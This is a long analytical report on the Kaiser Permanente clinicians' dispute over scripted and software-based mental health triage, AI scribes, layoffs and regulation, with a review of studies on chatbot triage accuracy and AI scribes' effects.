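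The clinicians also objected to the AI scribe, which Kaiser began rolling out in 2024. In *SF Supervisors Hold Hearing on Kaiser’s Push to Expand AI Use*, Maxwell (2026) described complaints that Kaiser had told clinicians little about who could access the recordings, and that some clinicians felt pressured to use the scribe to keep up with their caseloads. Kaiser says that patients must consent, that it keeps recordings for no more than 14 days, and that nobody uses them to train AI models.

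### Reports of misdirected patients

The best-documented case is from March 2025. A new patient who had recently attempted suicide by overdose called Kaiser for help. The attempt had happened more than five days earlier, and the patient answered no to the scripted question about the last five days. The operator booked an intake appointment more than a week away. Within minutes of starting that appointment, the therapist placed the patient on an involuntary psychiatric hold, and a hospital admitted the patient the same day. The therapist reported the case to the union on a form members use to record unsafe conditions.

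Both the question and the operator's lack of training could have contributed. The scripted question covers recent thoughts but not past attempts, so even an experienced clinician who read only that question might have missed the danger. But as the union argues, a clinician would have been free to ask more. The account is based on what the therapist learned afterwards, and the union did not produce a recording of the call.

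Between January and July 2025, therapists reported more than 70 examples of what they considered harmful triage. Some involved missed suicide risk. In others, operators booked patients with addictions into ordinary therapy intakes, delaying their referral to the addiction service by up to 10 business days. Therapists also said operators sent patients with severe symptoms to outside companies, which sent them back to Kaiser. Other patients arrived at general intake appointments with psychosis or eating disorders that needed specialist care.

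A year later, several clinicians were still describing similar problems in interviews for *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026), published by Capital & Main, a nonprofit news site that receives funding from both NUHW and CNA. Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician in Walnut Creek, said that her team had shrunk from nine people to three in just over three years. On a typical day, up to a third of her nearly two dozen calls were with patients who had struggled to get appropriate care. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a chronic-pain program, said that some patients she had referred for psychiatric care never heard from anyone, while others ended up in group classes when they needed more. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist in Oakland, described patients who completed Meru Health's 12-week program and came back more depressed.

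These reports are enough to justify an investigation, but they can't show how often the new system fails. The union says Kaiser triages thousands of patients a week, so 70 cases in about six months would be a tiny share even if therapists reported only one error in ten. Therapists also see the patients the system sent to them by mistake, but not those it correctly sent to a class or an outside therapist. And there is no comparable count of errors from the years when clinicians answered the phones. It would be much more informative to compare the urgency assigned at triage with what therapists found at intake, before and after January 2024.

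In response, Kaiser spokesperson Kathleen Chambers told Romeo that licensed clinicians make the assessments and the triage and treatment decisions, and that technology supports their judgment. She did not address individual cases.

### The unfair labor practice charge

NUHW's charge at the National Labor Relations Board concerns how Kaiser introduced the new triage system. The union says it formally asked to bargain over the system and repeatedly requested information about the operators' work, including their scripts. It says that by July 2025, after 18 months, Kaiser had refused to bargain and hadn't answered the requests. The union got the scripts from whistleblowers instead.

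The union's strike announcement tied the charge to the whole triage overhaul, but its July 2026 complaint links it specifically to the telephone operators. If the complaint is right, the formal basis for what became known as a strike over AI was mostly a dispute about people reading scripts.

There is no public sign that the labor board has ruled on the charge. The union mentioned the charge in its July 2026 complaint but gave no outcome. Kaiser did not address the charge in its April or June messages to the clinicians. In April, Kaiser defended its need to adapt as laws, technology and patients' expectations change. That is an argument for changing triage, but it doesn't answer the accusation that Kaiser refused to bargain.

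### The complaints to regulators

The union first complained to the state about the operators in 2025, in April for Southern California and in July for Northern California. On July 20, 2026, it complained to both the state regulator and the US Department of Labor, this time also about the e-visit. The state regulator told CalMatters that no union had previously filed a complaint against a health plan over algorithms and AI in mental health care.

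California law defines triage as an assessment by a doctor, registered nurse or other qualified health professional of how urgently a patient needs care. Unlicensed staff may ask questions on a licensed colleague's behalf, but they may not "under any circumstances" use the answers to assess the patient or decide when the patient needs to see a professional. This is the most direct rule against the operators' work as the union describes it. Its wording also weakens what would be Kaiser's best answer, that clinicians designed the script and the operators only follow it.

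The union's case against the e-visit relies mainly on a section of California's Health and Safety Code that covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool." Such a tool may not replace a health care provider's decision-making, or deny, delay or modify care on the grounds of medical necessity. Because the section covers algorithms as well as AI, Kaiser could be breaking the law even if it is right that the e-visit isn't AI.

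The section applies only to utilization review, the process by which a health plan decides whether care is medically necessary. The union argues that the e-visit is utilization review because patients can't get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser. Kaiser says the tool does not determine medical necessity. The case may depend on whether offering a patient a virtual program instead of a therapist modifies care or only suggests an option. The phone number on every screen supports Kaiser's position, but the patient with moderate symptoms was shown only two options, Meru Health or no appointment.

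The union also argues that Kaiser is practicing psychology and social work without a license, because state law counts assessment as part of the work of several licensed professions. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Romeo that California law requires a licensed professional to decide what level of care a patient needs.

The union overstates its evidence on suicide screening. It says the state cited Kaiser in February 2025 for "this precise violation," but the passage it quotes faults Kaiser's quality program for too little oversight of suicide screening and treatment, and doesn't mention the e-visit.

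The Department of Managed Health Care confirmed in July 2026 that it was investigating, but said that the details were confidential.

### Layoffs and outsourcing

The clinicians feared that Kaiser would do to their jobs what it had done to triage. The union said that Kaiser wanted sole authority to lay off therapists so that it could send more patients to outside providers, and that its proposal set out severance packages. Kaiser also refused to repeat wording from its Southern California contract that AI would assist therapists and not replace them. When the union's negotiators asked whether this meant layoffs, Kaiser's officials said they wanted "flexibility."

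That exchange is the union's account. Marcucci-Morris, who was on the bargaining committee, gave KQED a slightly fuller version, in which Kaiser said it didn't intend to replace therapists but couldn't predict the future well enough to put that in the contract. The account is believable because Kaiser wrote in its April message that it needed flexibility to use both its own clinicians and its external network, and that restrictive wording on technology would not be prudent. In response to fears of layoffs, Kaiser pointed to its record of employing and retaining staff.

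An employer with no plans for layoffs might still refuse to rule them out permanently because it doesn't know what the technology will do. But to a therapist, a company that asks for the power to lay people off and sets out the severance terms has at least considered using that power.

Outsourcing looks like the more immediate threat to the clinicians' jobs. In a report to the state, Kaiser Permanente said it had added more than 17,400 mental health providers across its network since 2022, thousands of them outside contractors and hundreds of them therapists it had hired itself. Kaiser says it needs both because demand for care has grown faster than the supply of clinicians. It has been expanding mainly through contractors, which it can keep doing without AI. Khalsa's triage team also shows how a kind of job can shrink without a layoff, though Romeo doesn't say where Khalsa's six colleagues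 went.

### The two settlements

Before the argument over AI, the clinicians already had reasons to distrust Kaiser's assurances. In October 2023 Kaiser agreed to a $200 million settlement with the state over long delays in mental health care. The Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser accused of violations months after state fine on mental healthcare* (2024) reported that the settlement consisted of a $50 million fine and $150 million that Kaiser agreed to invest in its services. Kaiser acknowledged in the agreement that it had too few mental health providers.

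In February 2026, Kaiser reached a $31 million settlement with the US Department of Labor. More than $28 million of it was for patients who had paid for mental health care outside Kaiser's network between 2021 and 2024. In its strike announcement, the union described the two settlements as more than $230 million in "penalties," but most of the money was for investing in care or repaying patients.

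Neither settlement was about AI, but the federal case involved questionnaires. The settlement announcement said that Kaiser had used patients' answers to improperly prevent patients from receiving care. Kaiser told Romeo that the matter did not involve AI, but that does not address the clinicians' worry about any system that uses a form to decide on care.

The state settlement also complicates the union's case for the old system, because the delays the state investigated occurred while licensed clinicians still handled triage. So bringing them back would not by itself shorten the wait for therapy. Kaiser says it now consistently meets the state's standards for timely access.

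### San Francisco's hearing and resolution

On July 21, 2026, the day after the union filed its e-visit complaint, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors held a hearing on Kaiser's mental health care and its contract proposals. Supervisor Chyanne Chen had called the hearing after constituents, including Kaiser employees, raised concerns. Clinicians described the new triage system and asked the supervisors to pressure Kaiser.

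Kaiser declined to attend and sent a statement repeating its denials about AI. Supervisor Rafael Mandelman said Kaiser's absence suggested the workers' account was "pretty accurate." The absence is weak evidence of that, since a company in contract talks and facing a new regulatory complaint has other reasons to avoid public questioning. But it left the supervisors without answers about how the e-visit works.

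Chen planned a resolution calling on Kaiser to promise in the contract that AI would help therapists rather than replace them, and to drop its proposal to refer more patients to contractors. By September 3 the board had adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health services (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*).

The resolution urges Kaiser to act but has no legal force, and the state, not the city, regulates health plans. The city has more influence as a customer. San Francisco, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025 to cover more than 39,000 employees and retirees. Mandelman said that the city didn't want its workers in a plan where they couldn't get the care they needed, but he didn't threaten to take the business elsewhere.

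## Kaiser's case

Kaiser did not attend the San Francisco hearing, but it had already argued its case at length in messages to employees and on its website. Its fullest statement about the clinicians' strike is the letter it sent them on March 16, two days before they walked out. Kaiser says that AI does not replace human assessment or make care decisions, and that it gives clinicians more time for patients.

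### Human decisions and saved time

In the letter, Kaiser called it "categorically untrue" that it intended to replace therapists with AI. Its spokesman Vincent Staupe extended the denial beyond AI in Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*, saying that no technology Kaiser uses makes clinical decisions or substitutes for human connection in mental health care. In a September 1 statement, *We continue normal operations as CNA conducts picketing* (2026), Kaiser said similarly that technology does not interfere with nurses' clinical judgment or replace them in delivering care, and that its contract with CNA already contains these principles.

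The argument about time starts from the fact that many clinicians finish their notes after hours. In a March brief on its use of AI, Kaiser Permanente (2026) cited a national survey in which about 75 percent of physicians with burnout symptoms named documentation as a cause. If software drafts the note, the clinician can look at the patient instead of the keyboard and still decide on the treatment.

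Kaiser also has a plausible business reason to keep its therapists. It says demand for mental health care is growing fast and clinicians are hard to find, and an employer facing such a shortage gains more from saving therapists' time than from dismissing them. Kaiser was not using AI to give therapy at the time of the strike, according to Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026), but the union feared it would be tempted to once the technology was good enough. The shortage could increase that temptation, since software might be the cheapest way to meet demand.

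### The tools

Kaiser's brief describes three tools: the AI scribe, the Advance Alert Monitor for hospital patients and a score that estimates members' social needs. The table adds two systems that Kaiser left out of the brief, Desktop Medicine and Preventus. Desktop Medicine is the message-sorting software that nurses criticized in 2024, and The Markup identified Preventus as an AI system for determining when to discharge patients.

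| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abridge, the AI scribe | Audio of the visit | A transcript and a draft note | The clinician, who reviews the note and files it |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Hospital patients' electronic health data, every hour | An alert when a patient's risk passes a threshold | Remote nurses, then staff at the bedside |
| Social Risk Score | Not stated in Kaiser's brief | Members likely to have trouble with food, money or housing | Kaiser contacts them and offers support |
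| Desktop Medicine | Patients' messages to their doctors | A category, which determines where the message goes | Whoever receives the message |
| Preventus | Unclear | Guidance on when to discharge a patient | Unclear |

The Advance Alert Monitor best fits Kaiser's description of AI. It can give up to 12 hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. A remote team of specialized nurses then reviews the case and works with the bedside staff to adjust the care plan, so at least two groups consider an alert before anyone changes the treatment.

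The Social Risk Score poses less medical risk. In 2024 Kaiser contacted nearly 1.3 million members by phone, text or email to offer help. If the score is wrong about someone, that person will probably get an unnecessary call or miss an offer of support.

Message handling fits Kaiser's description less well. A person still answers each message that Desktop Medicine sorts, but the software chooses which person, and that choice can affect how quickly anyone notices an emergency. In 2024 Kaiser cited doctors' overflowing inboxes, which are a good reason to sort messages but don't show how often the sorting goes wrong.

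Nurses also told The Markup that Kaiser had tested remote AI monitoring at Bay Area facilities for patients who need extra care. Kaiser refused to list its AI systems. Staupe said Kaiser does not share specifics of its internal technology, for security and operational reasons. Details of how a system works could help an attacker, but a list of names and purposes would reveal much less, and Kaiser already advertises several of the tools. In mid-2026, California lawmakers were considering a bill that would require health care providers to give employees a yearly inventory of automated systems.

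### The scribe in therapy sessions

Between October 2023 and December 2024, 7,260 Kaiser doctors in Northern California used AI scribes in about 2.6 million visits, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians*. Kaiser now counts more than 6 million such visits across the company. Doctors in mental health were among the more likely to use them, but these figures cover physicians, such as psychiatrists, not the psychologists and social workers who struck.

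The consent rules date from the start of the rollout. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Kaiser told doctors in 2023 to ask each patient's permission and record the answer in the patient's file. Trainers reminded doctors that they were still responsible for reviewing every note. Axios' *Health systems embrace AI scribes as business booms* (2025) reported that Kaiser requires clinicians to tell patients about the scribe, while its supplier, Abridge, only suggests it.

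The scribe raises harder questions in therapy because it records the whole session. A therapist's own notes might contain a few sentences about the patient's progress, but a transcript preserves nearly an hour of intimate conversation. Kaiser says the scribe is optional for clinicians and patients. Some therapists like it. Lisa Whelan, a social worker in Kaiser's San Jose pain clinic, told Proof News that its draft notes were "pretty darn good," although she wanted Kaiser to destroy each recording once she had finished the note.

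Other clinicians doubted that the choice was free or informed. Several said in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) that the consent process does not tell patients where Kaiser stores recordings, how long it keeps them, or who can access them. Ligia Pacheco, a Kaiser social worker in Southern California, said that when she was a patient, her doctor told her the scribe would be on instead of asking for her consent. The doctor stopped recording when she objected.

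Ilana Marcucci-Morris, who represents colleagues in disciplinary investigations over late notes, said that managers in those cases often recommend the scribe. If she is right, therapists who are behind on paperwork have a hard time refusing the scribe, even though Kaiser's policy makes it optional.

Kaiser has also been inconsistent about what it discloses. Its spokesperson told The Markup that Kaiser keeps recordings for no more than 14 days, but Staupe told Proof News only that it keeps the documentation for "a limited period." If 14 days is the rule, Kaiser could easily have clinicians tell patients that.

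### How Kaiser approves and checks tools

Kaiser says it evaluates every AI tool for quality, safety and equity before using it. According to its policy institute, Kaiser then keeps reassessing the tool's benefits and risks, monitors its performance and tracks patients' outcomes. A Kaiser fact sheet for employees lists seven principles whose initials spell PROTECT: privacy protecting, reliable, outcomes-driven, transparent, equitable, customer-focused and trustworthy. Under the transparency principle, Kaiser says it makes sure that patients know about and agree to its use of AI "when appropriate," but the fact sheet doesn't specify when that is.

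The scribe is the best public example of the process. A spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that more than a thousand clinicians assessed it before Kaiser made it available across the company. The program that rated advice nurses' tone of voice might be another example, since Kaiser stopped testing it after a few months. But Kaiser hasn't said why, so the reason could have been poor results, the nurses' petition or something else.

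Kaiser also supports outside scrutiny of AI in general. *Artificial intelligence*, on Kaiser Permanente's website, calls for large clinical trials, regular performance checks and tests that involve doctors, experts and patients. Vincent Liu, a Kaiser research scientist, said in the American Medical Association's *Kaiser Permanente's AI approach puts patients and doctors first* that many technologies lack real-world evidence for the claims made about them. A Kaiser program planned to give three to five health systems up to $750,000 each to test how AI affects patients.

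The nurses' union asks for much of this too, including testing before use and monitoring afterwards. The two sides differ more over who judges the results. In describing its process, Kaiser doesn't say what standard a tool must meet, how many tools have failed, or whether a nurse or therapist can block one. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how strict the review is.

### Hiring, flexibility and affordability

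Kaiser's main evidence that it won't replace therapists is that it has been hiring them. It told the clinicians in March that it had increased the number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25 percent in five years and doubled its mental health workforce in ten. If both figures describe the same workforce, its growth slowed from about 60 percent in the first five years to 25 percent in the next five. More than 400 trainees a year enroll in Kaiser's mental health training programs.

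These numbers are good evidence against the claim that Kaiser was already replacing therapists on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about the future, because Kaiser did most of the hiring before AI could do much of a therapist's work. The same is true of the nearly $2 billion that Kaiser told KQED it had invested in mental health since 2020. Some of that money went into expanding its provider network, and the clinicians see outside providers as a threat to their jobs.

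Kaiser said that the layoff language the union was citing had been in its labor contracts for decades. That is a fair reply about the existing language, since union contracts normally include layoff procedures. But Kaiser Permanente (2025) had told the clinicians in November that its "Model of Care" proposal also dealt with reductions in force. The union's suspicion is easier to understand because Kaiser was discussing layoffs in the same proposal as changes to how it delivers care.

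Kaiser argued that patients' needs and expectations change, so a contract shouldn't lock in one way of working for four years. Among other changes, it wanted to end fixed ratios of new to existing patients and adjust "indirect patient care time," which includes time for notes and coordination. Emma Olsen, a union steward at Kaiser in Vallejo, told Insurance Journal that management was trying to take this time away so that staff would see more people for less time each. Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) said the company's proposal kept time for documentation and coordination, with an updated definition.

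This dispute matters for Kaiser's promise that AI will free up time for patients. If an AI scribe saves a therapist an hour a week, Kaiser could let the therapist spend it on existing patients or fill it with another appointment. Both would give patients more time, and the extra appointment would help someone on a waiting list. But only spending the hour on existing patients would ease the therapist's workload, and Kaiser hasn't promised to use the time that way.

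Kaiser mentions affordability in nearly all of its bargaining messages. In *Negotiations underway on a new agreement* (Kaiser Permanente, 2026), it told nurses that care must remain affordable for its 4.7 million members in Northern California. AI was not among the seven topics it listed from the first five bargaining sessions. In its March brief, however, Kaiser said that responsible AI could help make health care more affordable, but it didn't say where the savings would come from. They could come from shorter hospital stays, which wouldn't eliminate jobs, or from needing fewer hours of staff time.

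### Nurses' pay and retention

Kaiser's September 1 statement was a response to nurses picketing over staffing and AI, but much of it was about pay. Kaiser said that a typical CNA staff nurse in Northern California earns more than $100 an hour before overtime, roughly 7 percent above market. It said the difference was about 15 percent in Fresno and Sacramento and 21 percent at its Los Angeles medical center. In April, Kaiser Permanente (2026) had said it generally aims to pay employees up to 10 percent above market on average.

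High pay suggests that the nurses' complaints about AI weren't just a way of asking for a decent wage, though it has no direct bearing on whether a hospital's software is safe. The pay figures are Kaiser's own, and its record on pay is open to dispute. CNA said Kaiser would pay more than 1,000 nurses wages it owed them, which the union estimated at tens of millions of dollars, according to KQED's *Kaiser Permanente to Pay Owed Wages to More Than 1,000 Nurses* (2026).

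Kaiser also said that 95 percent of its CNA nurses in Northern California stay each year. This is some evidence about working conditions, since nurses can find jobs elsewhere, though above-market pay also gives them a reason to put up with software they dislike. The average could also hide higher turnover in the call centers, where the complaints about monitoring were most detailed. If a fifth of the roughly 1,000 call-center nurses left every year, that would lower the overall retention rate by less than one percentage point.

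Kaiser said in its statement that it adjusts staffing shift by shift, using a patient classification system it developed with CNA nurses and nurse leaders. If this is the Epic acuity software that nurses criticized in 2024, Kaiser's account conflicts with the complaint that it introduced such systems without asking nurses. But Kaiser didn't name the system, so the two sides may be talking about different software or different stages of its introduction.

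### Kaiser on the sympathy strike

Kaiser objected to the nurses' strike mainly because of its effect on patients. In a statement quoted in BenefitsPRO's *23K Kaiser nurses join therapists on strike over mental health AI concerns* (2026), Lionel Sims, Kaiser's head of human resources in Northern California, said the company was "disappointed" that NUHW had called on its own members and CNA to walk away from patients for a day. In a release printed by The Business Journal, Kaiser called the disruption unfair to its members and patients. Kaiser had also said it was "disappointed" when CNA planned a sympathy strike in 2018, before AI was an issue between them.

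The strike burdened patients whose appointments Kaiser postponed, and they had no say in the dispute. That is an objection to the strike as a tactic, but it doesn't address the nurses' concerns about AI. Katy Roemer, a Kaiser nurse, told Insurance Journal that nurses wanted AI that is transparent and lets people do their jobs. Even if humans make the decisions, as Kaiser says, it may still not have met that request.

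Kaiser also accused NUHW of raising AI to distract from the real issues. The bargaining record gives some reason to doubt this. In September 2025, almost six months before the strike, Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining gains momentum with 2 new tentative agreements* (2025) reported that NUHW had proposed changes to contract language on introducing new technologies. The union may have emphasized AI more in public than in the talks, but it didn't invent the issue for the strike.

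### What the promise rules out

Taken literally, the promise that AI makes no care decisions rules out an AI therapist that treats patients on its own, software that discharges patients without a clinician's approval, and an alarm that automatically changes a treatment. These limits are important, and nothing in the public record shows that Kaiser has broken them with a system known to be AI.

The promise leaves a good deal open:

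- **Influence.** A nurse can make the final decision and still feel pressure to follow the software, as some advice nurses said they did.
- **Attention.** When the Advance Alert Monitor stays silent, the remote team has no alert to review. Bedside staff still look after the patient, but the algorithm has in effect decided who gets the extra check.
- **Staffing.** Kaiser may not count the number of nurses on a shift as a care decision, although it affects everyone's care.
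- **Other software.** A promise about AI doesn't cover a fixed script or a scored questionnaire.
- **Headcount.** If software prepares the work, fewer clinicians can make the same number of decisions. A human would still make every one of them.

Staupe's broader promise covers all technology, so it applies to other software too. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the e-visit, in which software offers a patient particular kinds of care within seconds. Kaiser could reply that the patient chooses among the options and can always call. Whether the promise holds would then depend on whether deciding which options to offer is a clinical decision, a term Kaiser hasn't defined.

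### Why Kaiser might not put it in a contract

The union argued that a company that means what it says about AI should be willing to put it in a contract. An honest employer might still hesitate, and not only because it doesn't know what the technology will do. If Kaiser broke a contract, an arbitrator could issue a binding ruling against it, whereas breaking a public statement would bring criticism.

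The outcome would also depend heavily on how the arbitrator read the word "replace." Kaiser might mean only that it won't dismiss a therapist and use a chatbot instead. NUHW could argue that the e-visit had already replaced triage calls handled by clinicians. A clause that seemed harmless could then force Kaiser to undo a system it had spent years building.

Kaiser's alternatives would have left it more discretion. In November 2025 it stood by wording that new technology "is intended to support clinicians in their work." That promise would be very hard to break, because Kaiser could truthfully say it had intended to support clinicians even if a tool ended up doing their jobs. In June 2026, Kaiser offered a committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives that would give "input and recommendations" on AI in mental health care. NUHW rejected it. The committee would have given clinicians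 a regular way to raise problems, but as Kaiser described it, management would have kept the final decision.

Kaiser had accepted firmer terms elsewhere, which weakens its position. Its therapists in Southern California already had the wording that NUHW wanted, and Kaiser said that the nurses' contract contained its principles on technology. So it is hard to argue that such language is unworkable in itself. Kaiser may have come to see the wording as riskier as AI improved, or it may have been withholding the wording to trade for something else. Staupe didn't answer Proof News' questions about the labor dispute.

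## What independent evidence says about safety and jobs

Kaiser and the unions disagree about whether software makes care less safe and whether it eliminates clinicians' jobs. Outside researchers have studied both questions, but mostly at other organizations and with other kinds of software, so how well their research applies to Kaiser matters as much as what they found.

### The study behind the union's claim

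In its strike announcement, the National Union of Healthcare Workers wrote that "studies show A.I. underestimates the severity of medical emergencies," but didn't name any studies. The most likely source is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which *Nature Medicine* published three weeks earlier. Gizmodo's headline, "ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds," is very close to the union's wording.

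ChatGPT Health is a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. To test it, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses in total. In each response, the tool had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going straight to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct answers.

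The tool rated 33 of 64 emergencies, or 51.6 percent, as less urgent than they were. In all 33 it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also overstated the urgency for 64.8 percent of the patients who could have stayed at home, mostly by telling them to book a doctor's appointment.

The 51.6 percent figure comes from 64 responses to only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers tested the tool on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, all 128 responses were correct. The study therefore supports the union's claim for some emergencies and one product, but it doesn't show that AI in general misses half of emergencies.

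The results on suicide are more relevant to Kaiser's therapists. Of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, only four triggered a banner offering the 988 crisis line. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal lab results, which were irrelevant to the suicide risk.

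OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design didn't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT for health questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found some support for that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original vignettes to six other AI models and changed only the form of the question and answer. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the time with the original prompt. The rate rose to 50 percent when the message read like a patient's own and the model answered in prose. With the same message but a one-letter answer, it was 21 percent.

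Every prose answer scored as a miss told the patient to get care the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a certain sign appeared. These answers were scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so the original result may still hold for that product. But the failure rate varied from 17 to 50 percent with the format of the test, so it is a poor basis for predicting how often any other system will fail.

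### Tests of psychiatric triage

The chatbot study closest to the clinicians' concerns is *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), by Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft, which sells AI products. The researchers tested the chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases, a quarter of them emergencies. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5 percent, the chatbots underestimated the urgency and recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. The responses cover only 28 different emergencies, so the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.8 to 15.9 percent.

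Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 rated the case as too urgent, and the chatbots did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week. Kaiser's therapists reported almost the opposite problem, mainly that patients were sent to too little care or sent too late.

Newer models weren't reliably safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The newer model caught a larger share of emergencies in two families, the same share in one and a smaller share in the other.

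Human triage isn't a perfect standard either. When the researchers gave 50 clinicians the same cases, two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level of urgency only 63 percent of the time. They were reading summaries and couldn't question a patient, so a therapist on the telephone might do better. Still, some apparent software errors are probably cases on which clinicians would disagree.

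Later tests found higher miss rates. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, under-triage ranged from 10 percent for ChatGPT to 22 percent for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Even ChatGPT gave a complete response in only 12 of 30 crisis cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported under-triage of high-risk breathing problems at rates of 8 percent for ChatGPT-5.5, 16 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 percent for Grok 4.1. Each rate is based on only 50 responses.

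### Why the results may not apply to Kaiser

These studies tested chatbots that read free text. Kaiser's e-visit asks multiple-choice questions and may just add up the scores. In the psychiatric study, a typical message was more than 500 words long and contained every fact the chatbot needed. The e-visit gets 15 answers, none of them about suicide. A chatbot can weigh the facts badly even when it has them all. The e-visit's biggest risk is probably that it misses facts because it never asks for them, so its error rate could be higher or lower than a chatbot's.

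Kaiser's telephone script might share a weakness with the chatbots. When chatbots underestimated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency, they often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly but cited the lack of suicidal intent or violence. A caller who has stopped eating because of psychosis could truthfully answer no to the operator's question about harm, and so not reach a licensed clinician right away.

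Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on fixed questionnaires in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*. They looked for studies of triage tools on real patients and found four, all of tools that followed fixed rules. Under-triage ranged from 2 to 17.2 percent and over-triage from 8 to 29 percent. The 17.2 percent was for a Finnish symptom checker, but most of those patients still got advice that the Finnish researchers counted as safe.

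That is mildly reassuring about simple rules, but none of the four was a mental health tool. The studies mostly measured whether the software agreed with a nurse or doctor, and none assessed adverse events. An emergency department's self-triage app was cautious, as the chatbots were. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* reports that the app under-triaged 6.3 percent of 2,274 walk-in patients and over-triaged 51.1 percent.

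People without clinical training also already triage callers in England's urgent care system. They make the first assessment using decision software, and a clinician then reassesses about half of the patients, according to Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*. So Kaiser's use of operators isn't reckless in itself, but much of its safety depends on how many callers a clinician reassesses and how soon.

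A questionnaire can also save time while keeping the clinician involved. In the randomized trial *Improving the time-efficiency of initial mental health assessment (triaging)*, patients filled in an online form about suicide risk, drug use and previous mental health problems, with room for written answers. A clinician then read the form and interviewed the patient by telephone. The interview was meant to be shorter because the clinician already had most of the background. This would address the therapists' main objection to the e-visit, though it would take more of their time than a fully automatic system.

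### What a miss rate means for 10,000 patients

A percentage can hide how many people a triage system misses, because the number also depends on how many of the patients are emergencies:

missed emergencies = patients screened × share who are emergencies × under-triage rate

If Kaiser screened 10,000 people and 2 percent of them, or 200, needed immediate help, it would miss 11 at the 5.5 percent miss rate from the psychiatric study. The table also gives results for a 5 percent share of emergencies. Both shares are illustrative, and the miss rates come from chatbots, not from Kaiser's system.

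| Miss rate among emergencies | Where the rate comes from | Missed if 2% are emergencies | Missed if 5% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | Weilnhammer and colleagues, psychiatric cases | 11 | 28 |
| 17% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original prompt | 34 | 85 |
| 51.6% | Ramaswamy and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis | 103 | 258 |

The first figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 because of the uncertainty in the psychiatric study alone. The union says Kaiser triages thousands of patients a week, so it could reach 10,000 in only a few weeks.

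The number of extra misses caused by replacing clinicians is the software's total minus the number clinicians would have missed. If clinicians would have missed 4 percent of the same 200 emergencies (again, only an illustration), they would have missed 8, so the software would add 3.

False alarms matter too. If the same system wrongly flagged 10 percent of the 9,800 patients without emergencies, it would send 980 people for immediate help along with the 189 emergencies it caught, so only about one in six flagged patients would have a real emergency. A cautious system may look safe in a test and still overwhelm the clinicians who have to see everyone it flags.

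The 17.2 percent for the Finnish symptom checker is the share of all patients who got less urgent advice than a nurse gave, including many who never had an emergency, so the figure doesn't belong in this formula.

### AI scribes

Researchers have tested AI scribes much more thoroughly than triage software, including in randomized trials. At UCLA, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians to write notes for two months with Nabla, with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or in their usual way. Physicians with Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5 percent compared with those writing notes the usual way. The difference with DAX Copilot was small and could have been due to chance. Burnout scores improved by about 7 percent with either scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, even though physicians used the scribes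 in only about a third of visits.

A trial at the University of Wisconsin is more relevant to Kaiser because it used Abridge, Kaiser's supplier. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reported that among 66 clinicians, burnout fell by 20 percent, time in notes by 21 minutes and work outside working hours by 30 minutes. When *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) excluded the most extreme 3 percent of observations, the after-hours saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant, but the saving in note-writing time remained.

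Two other studies also found little change in after-hours work. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at Duke tried two scribes in turn. Burnout scores fell with both, but the trial had no group without a scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a non-randomized study at five US hospitals, where more than 1,800 scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation.

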